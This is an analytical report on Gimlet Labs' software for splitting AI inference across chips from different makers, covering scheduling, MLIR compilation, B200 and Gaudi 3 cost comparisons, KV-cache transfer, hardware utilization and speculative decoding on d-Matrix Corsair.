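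Engineers have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. According to *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026), the standard shortcut is still HEFT, which goes through the tasks one at a time and assigns each to the processor that would finish it earliest, taking communication delays into account. HEFT produces a plan quickly, but the plan isn't guaranteed to be the best one, and the method is designed to finish the work early rather than to keep costs low.

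A harder problem for the paper's approach is that tasks affect each other's costs. *Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent LLM Workflows on Heterogeneous GPUs* (2026) argues that the cost of a plan depends jointly on when tasks become ready, how fast each device is, how long a model takes to load, how much memory the tasks need at their peak and whether later tasks can reuse a loaded model. For example, sending 70 GB of weights over a 400-gigabit link takes at least 1.4 seconds. This delays the task that triggers the loading but not the next task to use the model, so a single cost figure for each task and chip can't account for it.

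### From the plan to a running job

Solving the optimization for every request would take too long to meet a 120-millisecond limit. Asgar and colleagues therefore divide the work between a slow path, which makes plans in the background, and a fast path, which handles requests as they arrive.

The planner is on the slow path. It monitors which machines are free and what work is coming in, assigns tasks to hardware, and moves them when conditions change. For the voice agent, it might have placed the speech models on ordinary processors, prefill on one group of accelerators, and decode on another before the user speaks.

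When the user speaks, the request router on the fast path only has to pick among machines that are ready. It looks for one with the right model loaded and, if possible, the earlier conversation in its KV cache. For the typical coding-agent step described earlier, a machine without that cache must either repeat more than eight seconds of prefill or fetch the 39 GB cache from another machine, which takes about 0.8 seconds over a 400-gigabit link.

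Each accelerator machine has a runtime, a program that executes the part of the model the planner assigned to that machine. It also manages the machine's memory and sends measurements to the planner, which can use them to replace its estimates. The runtime hides differences between chips, so the rest of the system can give the same instructions to an NVIDIA machine as to an Intel one.

After prefill, the KV cache has to reach the machine that will do the decoding. The paper proposes sending it over a form of Ethernet that lets one machine write directly into another's memory. According to its calculations, links of 200 to 400 gigabits a second are enough for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. The transfer delays the second token of the answer rather than the first. A cache manager tracks where the caches are and moves rarely used ones to slower memory, disks or remote storage.

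Connecting chips from different makers is more complicated than the paper's diagram suggests. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet sometimes has to send data from an NVIDIA chip to an AMD one through an ordinary processor, and that performance falls rapidly unless the chips have other work during the transfer. Even successive generations of one maker's chips can store KV caches in different formats, so Gimlet has to convert the caches or write kernels that use a common format.

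### One program for many chips

A plan for dividing work among chips is useless if the program runs on only one type. Software for one chip generally doesn't run on another, and writing a separate version for each would multiply the work. Translating directly from five programming frameworks to six chips would require 30 translators, one for each pairing. With a common form in between, five translators into it and six out of it are enough, for a total of 11.

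A common form like this is called an intermediate representation. The paper uses MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), an open-source framework for building compilers. Engineers can use MLIR to define their own sets of operations, called dialects, at different levels of detail. Asgar and colleagues propose a dialect for agents, with operations such as calling a language model, using a tool or looking something up in memory.

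They demonstrate it on a small agent written in the style of LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The agent has a memory and two tools, a search engine and a calculator. In the initial translation, each of these is a single operation. The compiler then splits the model call into prefill and decode, and each tool call into a lookup and a computation. It can also represent each expert in a mixture-of-experts model as a separate operation that runs in parallel with the others.

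With the program in this form, the compiler can estimate how much arithmetic and memory each operation needs. These estimates supply the θ and t values for the optimization. The compiler can also merge neighbouring operations to avoid moving data between them. After the planner assigns the operations to chips, the compiler translates each one for its chip's own tools, such as NVIDIA's TensorRT.

Other developers also use MLIR to support new chips. *From KTIR to SpyreCode* (Simpson, 2026) describes an MLIR-based compiler for IBM's Spyre accelerator. Separate software first decides how to divide each kernel among Spyre's cores and which data to keep in on-chip memory, and the compiler carries out those decisions. So a common representation makes it easier to add a chip, but someone still has to write the part of the compiler specific to that chip. The chip also needs fast kernels, which Gimlet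 has tried to write automatically.

### What runs in Gimlet Cloud

Gimlet has been inconsistent about how much of this design is finished. On 20 October 2025, Gimlet Labs' *Designing infrastructure for running efficient AI workloads* described the components that such a system should have, including a planner, a scheduler, a compiler and an engine for shrinking models that is not in the July paper. In its launch post two days later, Gimlet described an orchestrator and a compiler as parts of a system it was already deploying in data centres with early customers.

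In March 2026, Asgar told Cerebral Valley that automatic kernel writing was the only layer not running live. That would mean the software already splits workloads and compiles the parts for different chips automatically. But in April, Gimlet Labs' home page still listed the MLIR compiler, scheduling to meet latency targets and the convex cost model under current research, separately from Gimlet Cloud. Both descriptions could be accurate if the cloud uses simpler versions of these. The home page may also have been out of date.

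In their Series B post in September, Asgar and colleagues wrote that the software schedules the parts of a model according to the customer's latency targets and the hardware available. If the chips that normally handle decode are full, it starts more decode work on other chips. Raghuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Investing in Gimlet* that the software plans each workload to balance latency, throughput and cost, and that it can divide a model by layer or even by individual operation. They work at Andreessen Horowitz, which led the Series B, and Raghuram had already invested in Gimlet's seed round.

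All of this resembles the planner in the 2025 paper, but neither post mentions convex optimization or MLIR. Gimlet could get similar behaviour from a shortcut like HEFT, or from rules its engineers write for each customer.

The most specific evidence of a working system is Lagonsin's report in October that, after several quarters of joint work with customers, Gimlet's software was directing different phases of inference to Cerebras processors and GPUs in private deployments. With only two types of accelerator, engineers could assign the work by hand. The paper's optimization would be more useful for a cloud with many types of chip and many customers competing for them. Asgar and colleagues did not test that case in 2025, because their simulation assumed an unlimited supply of every chip.

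## Do mixed chips lower the cost of inference?

Gimlet's main evidence on cost is a simulation in the July 2025 paper by Asgar and colleagues. The simulation applies their planning method to real chips and prices, and it shows that NVIDIA and Intel hardware together can produce tokens more cheaply than NVIDIA hardware alone. The idea makes sense, but the size of the saving depends heavily on what an operator pays for electricity and buildings, and the paper mostly omits the cost of buildings.

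### The B200 and Gaudi 3 study

The study models the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, each at two bytes per parameter (FP16) and at one (FP8). One workload has 4,096 input tokens and 512 output tokens, as when summarizing a document. The other has 512 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens, as when reasoning at length before answering. An interactive service has to produce the first token within 250 milliseconds and each later one within 20 milliseconds. An offline service has no time limits and aims only to maximize tokens per dollar.

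The six accelerators are NVIDIA's A40, A100, H100 and B200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3. The baseline uses separate groups of H100s for prefill and decode. The paper compares other pairs of accelerators with this baseline by total cost of ownership (TCO), the cost of buying and running the hardware relative to the tokens it produces.

*Splitting LLM inference across different hardware platforms*, an October 2025 blog post by Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the best overall results from using B200s for prefill and Gaudi 3s for decode. This pair achieved about three times the baseline on long prompts and up to four times on long answers. B200s alone achieved around 2.5 times the baseline on long answers, so the mixed pair was about 1.6 times better. The post's headline figure is a 1.7-times advantage on "common workloads" over a split between chips from a single vendor.

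The paper also found that H100s paired with Gaudi 3s often matched or slightly beat B200s alone. A company with many H100s could add cheap decode chips instead of replacing them all.

The explanation is mostly price. The paper lists a Gaudi 3 at $12,500 and a B200 at $40,000. Memory bandwidth limits decode, and the Intel chip has 46% of the B200's bandwidth for 31% of the price.

The paper is less consistent about prefill. In its analysis, Gaudi 3 is the most cost-effective prefill chip for long prompts, but the post recommends the B200. Both could be right, depending on precision. Intel (2025) lists Gaudi 3's speed as 1,678 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS) at both 16 and 8 bits, whereas NVIDIA's chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. At 16 bits, a Gaudi 3 costs about $7 per TFLOPS and a B200 about $18. At 8 bits, the B200's cost falls to $9 per TFLOPS, and its greater speed makes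 the 250-millisecond limit easier to meet.

Intel had an interest in the outcome. Sachin Katti, one of the paper's three authors, worked there, and StorageReview's *Intel Targets AI inference at OCP 2025 with Crescent Island GPU* names him as Intel's chief technology officer that October. At the same industry event, Intel presented a rack combining B200s with Gaudi 3s. According to Zuhair, in *Intel Finds a Lifeline For its AI Chips*, the rack supposedly achieved 1.7 times faster prefill than B200s alone on small models, a claim nobody had independently tested. Gimlet's figure is also 1.7, but it measures something else. Intel's claim is odd because the B200s do the prefill both in the rack and on their own. One of the two claims may be a garbled version of the other.

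### Checking the speeds and prices

The cost figures come from a roofline model, which estimates a chip's speed from whichever limits it first, arithmetic or memory bandwidth. Asgar and colleagues benchmarked the H100, B200 and Gaudi 3 and fitted the model to the results. The speeds are therefore partly based on measurements, but the savings from pairing the chips are calculated. The model assumes unlimited hardware, a continuous supply of work and the largest batches the limits allow.

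One of the paper's inputs, the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, is twice what it should be. The paper lists 1,979 TFLOPS and states that all its figures are for dense computation, but NVIDIA's data sheet gives that number only "with sparsity", a shortcut for models with many zeros. The paper's B200 figure of 2,250 is dense, so the table makes the B200 look 14% faster than the H100 when it is more than twice as fast.

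For example, prefilling 4,096 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 573 trillion operations. At the listed speed, two H100s could do this within 250 milliseconds. At the real speed, at least three H100s would be needed, even at perfect efficiency. The error favours the H100, so it could make the B200's gain over the baseline look too small and the H100 and Gaudi 3 pair look too good. It would matter little if the fitted measurements override the listed speeds, but the paper doesn't explain how it combines them.

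The hourly costs are harder to follow. The $25,000 price of an H100, spread evenly over four years, comes to $0.71 an hour before electricity, yet the paper lists the chip's operating cost as $0.60. With the paper's assumptions of 8% interest and electricity at $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, the total should be about $1.12.

The column may leave out the purchase price. *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator* (Kaplan, 2024) lists the air-cooled Gaudi 3's power draw as 900 watts, so its electricity costs $0.36 an hour. Four years of compound interest on $12,500 adds $0.13, for a total of $0.49, which matches the listed figure. The same calculation gives $0.55 for the H100, so leaving out the purchase price doesn't fully explain the column. The paper doesn't specify whether its model adds the purchase price separately.

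The ranking of the chips depends on this. The table below shows how much memory bandwidth a buyer gets for the money, assuming a B200 draws 1,000 watts.

| Cost basis | H100 | B200 | Gaudi 3 | Gaudi 3 compared with B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price (GB/s per $1,000) | 134 | 200 | 296 | 48% more |
| Listed operating cost (GB/s per cent an hour) | 56 | 96 | 76 | 22% less |
| Four-year loan at 8% plus electricity (GB/s per cent an hour) | 30 | 46 | 48 | 3% more |

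If the model had used only the listed operating costs, B200s should have been cheaper than Gaudi 3s for decode. With the full cost of the loan and electricity included, the two are nearly equal. The assumed electricity price is several times what large American data centres usually pay. This puts the Gaudi 3 at a disadvantage because it draws almost as much power as a B200 but has less than half the bandwidth. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the Gaudi 3's advantage would be 34%.

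None of these figures reaches 60% or 70%, so the study's result must also depend on the Gaudi 3 making better use of its bandwidth.

### An outside comparison

*An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for that. It compared the H100 with the Gaudi 2, the Gaudi 3's predecessor. Its authors work at the Korean cloud company NAVER and two Korean universities, though several have also published with Intel engineers. The Gaudi 2 was about as fast as the H100 in decode with an 8-billion-parameter Llama at 8 bits, despite having 27% less bandwidth. This is partly because decode multiplies long, thin matrices, which the Gaudi 2's few large arithmetic units handle more efficiently. In prefill, the H100 was up to twice as fast.

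If the Gaudi 3 had the same edge over the B200, its decode advantage per dollar would rise to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on whether the calculation includes electricity and interest. Gimlet's figure of 1.7 falls within that range. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test either chip, so this only makes Gimlet's figure plausible.

They also found that the Gaudi 2's advantage shrinks with long texts. Attention involves calculating exponentials, and NVIDIA's GPUs have dedicated circuits for this, while the Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 use slower general-purpose units. Gimlet's study stops at 4,608 tokens of text, so it covers the lengths that suit Gaudi best and omits the longer ones that matter most to Gimlet's customers. The median coding-agent step described earlier has 119,000 tokens in its cache.

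Kim and colleagues also include a cost that Gimlet's study excludes. Power equipment, cooling and networking often cost as much as the chips, and slower chips need more of everything. For the same traffic, the cost of system A relative to system B is

(S × price ratio + I) ÷ (throughput ratio × (S + I)),

where S is the cost of one of B's servers, I is the cost of the infrastructure for it, and both ratios divide A's figure by B's. The formula assumes that a server of either type needs equally expensive infrastructure.

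Suppose S and I are equal, as in their main example, and decode throughput is proportional to bandwidth. With a price ratio of 0.31 and a throughput ratio of 0.46, decode costs 42% more on Gaudi 3s than on B200s. Even if the Gaudi 3s were free, decode would cost 8% more on them. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has similarly boasted that competitors' chips aren't cheap enough even at no charge. If the Gaudi 3 had the efficiency edge described above, the difference would fall to about 4%.

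Infrastructure doesn't always take half the budget. Without the efficiency edge, Gaudi 3s would be cheaper for decode if infrastructure and electricity made up less than about 22% of the total cost of a B200 system. An operator with spare space and power might stay below that share, but one building a new data centre probably wouldn't.

### Moving the KV cache

Asgar and colleagues calculate the bandwidth each chip needs to move the KV cache from prefill to decode as follows:

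- sending = cache size ÷ (time to first token × number of prefill chips)
- receiving = cache size ÷ (time between tokens × number of decode chips)

Llama 3 70B's cache for 32,768 tokens is about 10.7 GB at two bytes per value, or 86 gigabits. With eight chips on each side and the study's time limits, each prefill chip has to send 86 ÷ (0.25 × 8), or 43 gigabits a second, and each decode chip has to receive 86 ÷ (0.02 × 8), or 537 gigabits a second.

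The second result contradicts the paper's claim that links of 200 to 400 gigabits a second are enough for prompts of this length. The claim would hold with 11 or more decode chips on 400-gigabit links, or with a cache that uses one byte per value, which would need 268 gigabits a second. It also holds for the 8-billion-parameter model, which needs 215 gigabits a second.

The higher requirement hardly matters in practice, because the second formula assumes that the whole cache crosses the network between the first and second tokens. The prefill chips can instead send each layer's share as soon as they finish it, while they work on the next. The transfer then happens during the 250 milliseconds of prefill, and each decode chip receives data at the same 43 gigabits a second. Only the last of the 80 layers is left to send after prefill, which takes less than a millisecond over eight 200-gigabit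 links. According to Asgar and colleagues, *Splitwise*, a 2024 study by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft, measured a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds with this method.

Even without overlap, eight 400-gigabit links would move the cache in 27 milliseconds, and eight 200-gigabit links would take 54. The user would wait slightly longer for the second token, but later tokens would not be delayed. The main limit is sustained traffic. When several prompts arrive together, the bandwidth needed grows in proportion to their number, and overlap cannot help once the links are always full.

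The post reports that converting the cache from NVIDIA's format to Intel's takes 20 to 50 microseconds. That figure must be for a short prompt or part of a cache, because a B200 needs over a millisecond just to read 10.7 GB. But even a few milliseconds for a long prompt would be negligible.

With agents, the prefill chips also need the cache of the earlier text, which is 39 GB in the median coding-agent step. The operator can keep a second copy on the prefill side, which takes up memory, or send the cache back and forth at every step. The study's workloads contain no reused text, so they don't include this overhead.

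### How much hardware sits idle?

Gimlet also argues that most AI hardware capacity goes to waste. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that utilization is "between 10% and 50% depending on who you ask", and that at 20%, only $140 billion of $700 billion in spending pays for useful work.

The range is so wide partly because people measure different things. The H100 serving 20 users in the earlier example uses all of its memory bandwidth but only 6% of its arithmetic capacity. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that the usual single percentage cannot show why utilization is low. The chip may be waiting for memory, or the matrices may be a poor fit for its arithmetic units.

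Measurements of completely idle time are easier to interpret. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to less popular language models. If the operator had released a model's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request, 47.8% of GPU time would have become available. Most of that time came in stretches of more than an hour, but half of the stretches lasted about a minute or less, too short for many other jobs. A frontier lab's most popular models presumably have far fewer idle hours.

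GPU memory is often partly unused too. *Harvest* (2026) cites a study of a large cloud provider's inference cluster in which GPUs used 43% of their memory on average, with a median of 29%. In another cluster, used to develop language models, half of the GPUs used more than 75%.

The most striking figure comes from Cast AI, which reported average GPU utilization of 5% across 23,000 clusters (Knowles, 2026, *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*). Cast AI sells software for reducing such waste, and its sample consists of businesses in general rather than AI labs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) examines GPUs that sit idle in the middle of a job, but cautions that its academic cluster doesn't represent all commercial fleets.

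An operator can make better use of idle hardware without mixing chips. An H100 that costs $1.12 an hour and works 40% of the time costs $2.80 per useful hour. Sharing it between models or running offline jobs at night could keep it busy 80% of the time, which would halve that to $1.40. Gimlet's cost study assumes that every chip always has work, so its 1.7-fold gain comes entirely from choosing different chips. An operator who achieved both gains would cut costs by a factor of 3.4.

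Some causes of idle GPUs are also hard to fix with scheduling software. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters, where idle GPUs were scattered across machines, reserved by users, too far apart on the network, or without suitable processors to work with.

Mixing chips can even increase idle time, because the right ratio of one chip to another changes with the traffic. This example assumes the 70-billion-parameter model with one-byte parameters, chips running at their full rated speeds and 20 milliseconds per output token. If each request has 4,096 input tokens and 512 output tokens, one B200 doing prefill can keep about two Gaudi 3s busy with decode. With 512 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens, it can keep about 66 busy. If an operator bought two Gaudi 3s per B200 and then received only the second kind of request, the B200s would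 have almost nothing to prefill.

With identical chips, the operator could simply move some from prefill to decode. B200s can do decode too, so Asgar and colleagues propose pooling all the chips and assigning work by demand. This keeps the B200s busy, but each one moved to decode reduces the saving that justified buying Gaudi 3s.

### Other chips and newer prices

*Splitwise* compared H100s with A100s, the previous generation. According to the Gimlet post, using H100s for both prefill and decode gave the best throughput for a fixed amount of power, while using A100s for both gave the best throughput for a fixed budget. Using H100s for prefill and A100s for decode did well on both measures. The mix was therefore a good compromise for an operator short of both money and power, though it wasn't the cheapest option.

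Companies have since tested other pairs, though mostly for speed. AI Infra Summit (2026) reported in July that the chipmaker SambaNova had combined four older NVIDIA H200s for prefill with a rack of 16 of its own accelerators for decode. The system produced 763 tokens a second with 10,000 input tokens, several times faster than GPU-only services, by the company's account. It isn't possible to tell whether the tokens were cheaper without knowing the cost of the rack and the number of users it served.

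Gimlet's winning pair of chips may not be available for long. *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) reported in October that Intel still sells the Gaudi 3 but has moved its plans to GPUs, starting with an inference chip called Crescent Island. The study's prices are also out of date, since they come from resellers' listings in June 2025. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* reported that GPU prices in Amazon's cloud were rising for the first time since the service began in 2006. Higher prices make it more attractive to keep old H100s instead of buying new chips, but they also raise what an owner could earn by renting those H100s out.

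## Does splitting one model across different chips make it faster?

It can, if the slowest step moves to a chip that does it faster and the transfers between chips take less time than the move saves. For a single user, that step is usually decode, and the faster chip is SRAM-centric. Such chips hold little data, so engineers look for a small part of the work that reads memory constantly. In March 2026, Gimlet and the chipmaker d-Matrix chose a small draft model and reported speedups of 2 to 10 times, but in their example most of the improvement comes from a technique that also works on GPUs alone.

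### Three places to cut

In their Series B post, Asgar and colleagues name three ways to divide a model, which differ mainly in how often the chips have to exchange data.

| Split | One group of chips | The other group | When they exchange data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill from decode | Reads the prompt | Writes the answer | Once per request |
| Draft from check | Guesses several tokens | Checks the guesses | Twice per round of guesses |
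| Attention from feed-forward layers | Looks up earlier tokens in the KV cache | Does the rest of each layer's work | Twice per layer for every token |

Separating prefill from decode keeps one user's long prompt from delaying other users' next tokens. An operator who runs both on the same chips can instead process prompts in small chunks, but *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) found that chunking helps most when latency targets are loose and traffic is mainly long answers.

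Splitting the model can also let decode run on a much faster chip. On 13 March 2026, Amazon's cloud division and Cerebras announced a service that uses Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras CS-3 systems for decode. According to Cerebras' *Disaggregated inference*, each CS-3 has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, about 2,600 times that of a B200. Two of them could hold the 70 GB model from the earlier example, and the bandwidth formula gives a limit of 300,000 tokens a second for one user.

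Nobody comes close to that speed. Cerebras serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, and though that model is much larger, its size explains only part of the gap. Each token still has to pass through the layers in order and cross from one wafer to the next, and once memory is this fast, those delays determine the speed.

Cerebras also runs whole models on its own machines, so the split isn't what makes a CS-3 fast. Amazon says the benefit is capacity, because the CS-3 can be used entirely for generating output tokens when Trainium does the prefill. In July, d-Matrix (2026) announced a similar arrangement at the inference provider Parasail, with NVIDIA GPUs for prefill and d-Matrix's Corsair accelerators for decode. d-Matrix and Parasail promised to release detailed performance results later.

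A finer split puts each layer's attention step and feed-forward network on different chips. The attention step reads the KV cache, which grows with the text and the number of users. The feed-forward network processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters, and its size stays fixed. Lockwood's *Disaggregated inferencing* calls this split the "next frontier" and credits the Chinese developer StepFun with proposing it. Lockwood also thinks NVIDIA acquired Groq's technology for this purpose, because the feed-forward layers can go into Groq's SRAM while attention stays on Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA said in August that its Groq-based rack was already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

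The frequent transfers between chips limit how much this can speed up the model. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so at two transfers per layer, each token would need 160. If each transfer took 10 microseconds, they would add 1.6 milliseconds per token. That adds about 8% to the time per token at 48 tokens a second, but an operator aiming for 1,000 tokens a second has only one millisecond in total for each token. Consistent with this, Asgar and colleagues claim the lowest latency for separating prefill from decode, and higher throughput for the other two methods.

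Lockwood thinks the method is practical only for mixture-of-experts models, where chips already exchange data at every layer. But *Efficient Heterogeneous Large Language Model Decoding* (2024) used Llama 3 70B, a dense model, to argue for moving attention to different GPUs. Its premise was that H100s often use less than 20% of their arithmetic capacity during decode, because KV caches fill the memory before the batch is large enough to use more. The software for splitting models this way is still new. In July 2026, vLLM (2026), an open-source inference project, released an experimental plugin that supports the split on NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

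### Guessing and checking

Gimlet's test with d-Matrix separated drafting from checking, which are the two halves of speculative decoding. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, showed how a small draft model can speed up a large target model without changing what it writes. Each round has three steps:

1. The draft model guesses the next k tokens, normally one after another.
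2. The target model processes all k guesses in one pass, as it would part of a prompt, and works out how likely it would have been to write each of them.
3. The system keeps the guesses up to the first rejection. The target's pass also supplies one more token, which replaces the rejected guess or, if there was none, extends the text.

Each round reads the target's parameters only once, and even if every guess is wrong, it still yields a token.

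The rule for rejecting guesses makes the output probabilities match the target model's. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the target model gives them 45% and 55%. The system keeps every "dog" guess, because the draft model gives "dog" a lower probability than the target does, and keeps "cat" three times out of four (45 ÷ 60). "Cat" therefore appears 45% of the time. The system replaces the rejected "cat" guesses, which are 15% of all guesses, with "dog", raising "dog" from 40% to 55%.

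If the target accepts each guess with the same probability a, the chance that it accepts the first j guesses in a row is aʲ. The expected number of accepted tokens in a draft of length k is the sum of these chances:

accepted tokens = a + a² + … + aᵏ = a(1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a).

With a = 0.926 and k = 5, the result is 4. Leviathan and colleagues also count the target model's own token, so their formula gives 5.

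### Why fast drafting favours long drafts

Drafting takes time too. If c is the time to draft one token divided by the time for one check, the speedup over ordinary decoding is

(accepted tokens + 1) ÷ (1 + k × c).

The table uses invented times to show how this works. A check takes 10 milliseconds however long the draft is, a GPU drafts a token in 2 milliseconds, and an SRAM-centric chip drafts one in 0.2 milliseconds. The acceptance rate is 92.6% throughout. Without drafting, the user would get 100 tokens a second.

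| Draft length | Tokens per round | Drafting on the GPU | Drafting on the SRAM-centric chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 250 tokens/s | 454 tokens/s | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 257 tokens/s | 643 tokens/s | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 216 tokens/s | 773 tokens/s | 3.6 |
| 40 | 12.9 | 144 tokens/s | 719 tokens/s | 5.0 |

Drafting 40 tokens takes 80 milliseconds on the GPU, far longer than checking them, and most of the later guesses go unused. The faster chip drafts them in 8 milliseconds, so long drafts add little time, and its advantage over the GPU grows with the length of the draft.

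The fivefold speedup in the last column exaggerates the faster chip's advantage, though, because nobody with only GPUs would draft 40 tokens at a time. With each system at its best draft length, the speeds are 773 and 257 tokens a second, a threefold speedup.

Putting the two models on different chips also leaves each chip idle part of the time. With 20-token drafts, the SRAM-centric chip would work for 4 milliseconds of every 14 and sit idle during the check, while the GPU would sit idle during the drafting. The operator can fill these gaps with other users' requests. *StarSD* (2026) keeps the drafting chip busy by having one draft model serve several target models.

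### The test with d-Matrix

Gimlet Labs published the test on 11 March 2026 as *Low-Latency Inference with Speculative Decoding on d-Matrix Corsair and GPU*. The target was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and the draft model had 1.6 billion parameters. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Gimlet compared three set-ups:

- GPUs without speculative decoding
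- GPUs that ran both the draft model and the target
- GPUs that ran the target, with the draft model on Corsair.

A Corsair card has 2 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s. At one byte per parameter, the draft model takes up 1.6 GB and just fits on one card. The target model would fill about 30 cards, even at half a byte per parameter.

The remaining 0.4 GB has to hold the draft model's own KV cache. For a model shaped like Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, each user's 9,000-token text takes about 0.15 GB at one byte per number, so there is room for two users. Serving more users would require more cards or the use of each card's slower memory, which holds up to 256 GB, according to Converge Digest.

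Gimlet reported that requests finished 2 to 5 times faster in configurations tuned for interactivity and up to 10 times faster in those tuned for low energy use. It compared these results with those of the same draft model on GPUs, at equal energy consumption. A day later, d-Matrix (2026) and Gimlet announced "10x speed ups", the top of that range, and said they planned to offer the combination to selected customers in the second half of the year.

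Equal energy is a better basis for comparison than the equal power in Gimlet's funding announcements. If it means energy per request, which is the natural reading, Gimlet can't have gained the speed simply by serving fewer people with the same electricity. The condition also matters because Corsair cards add substantially to a system's power needs. Joshi's *D-Matrix Samples AI Chiplet* lists the pre-production card at 600 watts, close to the 700 of an H100, so an all-GPU system with the same power budget could have almost one more H100 for every Corsair card.

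The test doesn't cover cost, and its speedups come from a combination of measured and modelled figures rather than direct timings of a running system. Gimlet also didn't name the GPU, and the choice of GPU makes a large difference. Reading the 1.6 GB draft model once takes at least 0.48 milliseconds on an H100, 0.2 on a B200 and 0.011 on a Corsair.

Asgar gave a hint about which GPU the test used when he told Cerebral Valley that Corsair has about 20 times the memory bandwidth of a high-end GPU. Corsair has 19 times the bandwidth of a B200 and 45 times that of an H100, so his figure fits the B200 much better, though he may not have had the test's GPU in mind. The bandwidth ratio also doesn't give the difference in drafting speed, because a model this small spends much of its time launching kernels and passing results between layers. Corsair reads memory so fast that these delays must make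 up nearly all of its drafting time.

### Are the guesses that good?

Gimlet assumed coding work with a high acceptance rate. In the post's table, the target model accepts 4 tokens of a 5-token draft and 20 of a 40-token draft. The formula gives both figures only if the acceptance rate is 92.6% for the short draft and 96.2% for the long one. At 92.6%, the long draft would yield about 12 accepted tokens instead of 20.

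A rising acceptance rate is unusual. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) notes that acceptance typically falls at deeper positions in a draft, because later guesses build on earlier ones that may be slightly off. The rate could rise if the software used long drafts only for predictable passages, such as code copied from the prompt, but the average over a whole answer would then be lower than 20 accepted tokens per round.

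This assumption matters most where Corsair looks best. In the invented example with 40-token drafts, the faster chip's speed would rise from 719 to 1,167 tokens a second if 20 tokens were accepted. At the constant rate, the chip would do better with 20-token drafts than with 40-token ones.

Published measurements also make 92.6% look optimistic. *LK Losses* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b with EAGLE-3, a popular method in which a small add-on network guesses tokens from the target's internal state. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each check produced about 2.5 tokens, and the speedup was between 1.5 and 1.6 times. At 92.6%, Gimlet's 5-token drafts would produce 5 tokens per check. Its draft model may be larger and better than those in the paper, but it would have to be much better to reach that figure.

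Code isn't always easier to predict than chat. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 54% for code and 57% for chat, using a 1-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter target. At 54%, a 5-token draft yields 1.12 accepted tokens on average and a 40-token draft yields 1.17, so drafting further ahead would add almost nothing, however fast the chip.

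*Speculative Decoding* (2026) supports Gimlet's choice of workload better. With EAGLE-3, it found an average of 4.2 tokens per check for code editing and 3.1 for chat. But finding a matching phrase in the earlier text and copying what followed it produced 7.3 tokens per check on the same code-editing task, because edited code repeats much of the original. Copying needs no draft model and takes almost no time, so an operator may not need a fast drafting chip for the work where long drafts help most.

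### Long drafts take longer to check

The invented example also oversimplified checking by assuming that every draft takes the same time to check. This is nearly true for a dense model with few users, because the chip reads all the parameters anyway. But gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, and each token uses only 4 of the 128 experts in a layer. If tokens picked experts at random, a 5-token draft and the token after it would need about 22 experts per layer, and a 40-token draft would need about 93. Checking the longer draft would therefore require reading roughly four times as much expert data. The real difference is probably smaller because neighbouring tokens often share experts, and it disappears when enough users share the chip that every pass reads nearly all the experts.

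With many users, arithmetic becomes the problem. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026), from the organisation behind the open-source inference engine SGLang, explains that checking K drafted tokens for each of B users means processing B × K tokens at every step. Past some point, drafting takes more time than it saves. Erdil's formula put that point at roughly 295 tokens for a dense model on an H100. A 40-token draft involves 41 positions per user, so about seven users would reach the limit, compared with about 49 for 5-token drafts.

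DSpark, the method LMSYS added to SGLang, therefore checks fewer tokens when the draft model's confidence is low. Gimlet could do the same, but long drafts would still suit a service that has few users per chip and charges each of them a high price for speed.

### How much of the speedup comes from Corsair?

The post's latency breakdown for one request shows the two gains separately. Without speculative decoding, the GPUs take about 25 seconds. Speculative decoding with the draft model also on GPUs cuts the time more than fivefold, to under 5 seconds. Moving the draft model to Corsair cuts it by another factor of 2.6, to under 2 seconds.

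So Corsair's contribution in this example is near the bottom of the advertised range of 2 to 10. That is still a large improvement for an agent that makes dozens of calls in a row, but the bigger gain comes from software that a GPU owner can install without buying new hardware.

Even the fivefold gain on GPUs depends on the generous acceptance rates. A 5-token draft with 4 accepted guesses yields 5 tokens per check, which speeds up decode fivefold only if drafting takes no time. The breakdown presumably uses longer drafts. Other results for separate draft models on GPUs are lower. In *Up to 3.55x Faster*, Ruiz (2026) added support for such models to vLLM and measured speedups of up to 3.55 times on code editing. Erdil modelled a busier service, with 80% acceptance and a fixed cost per token, and calculated a gain of 66% for Llama 3 70B.

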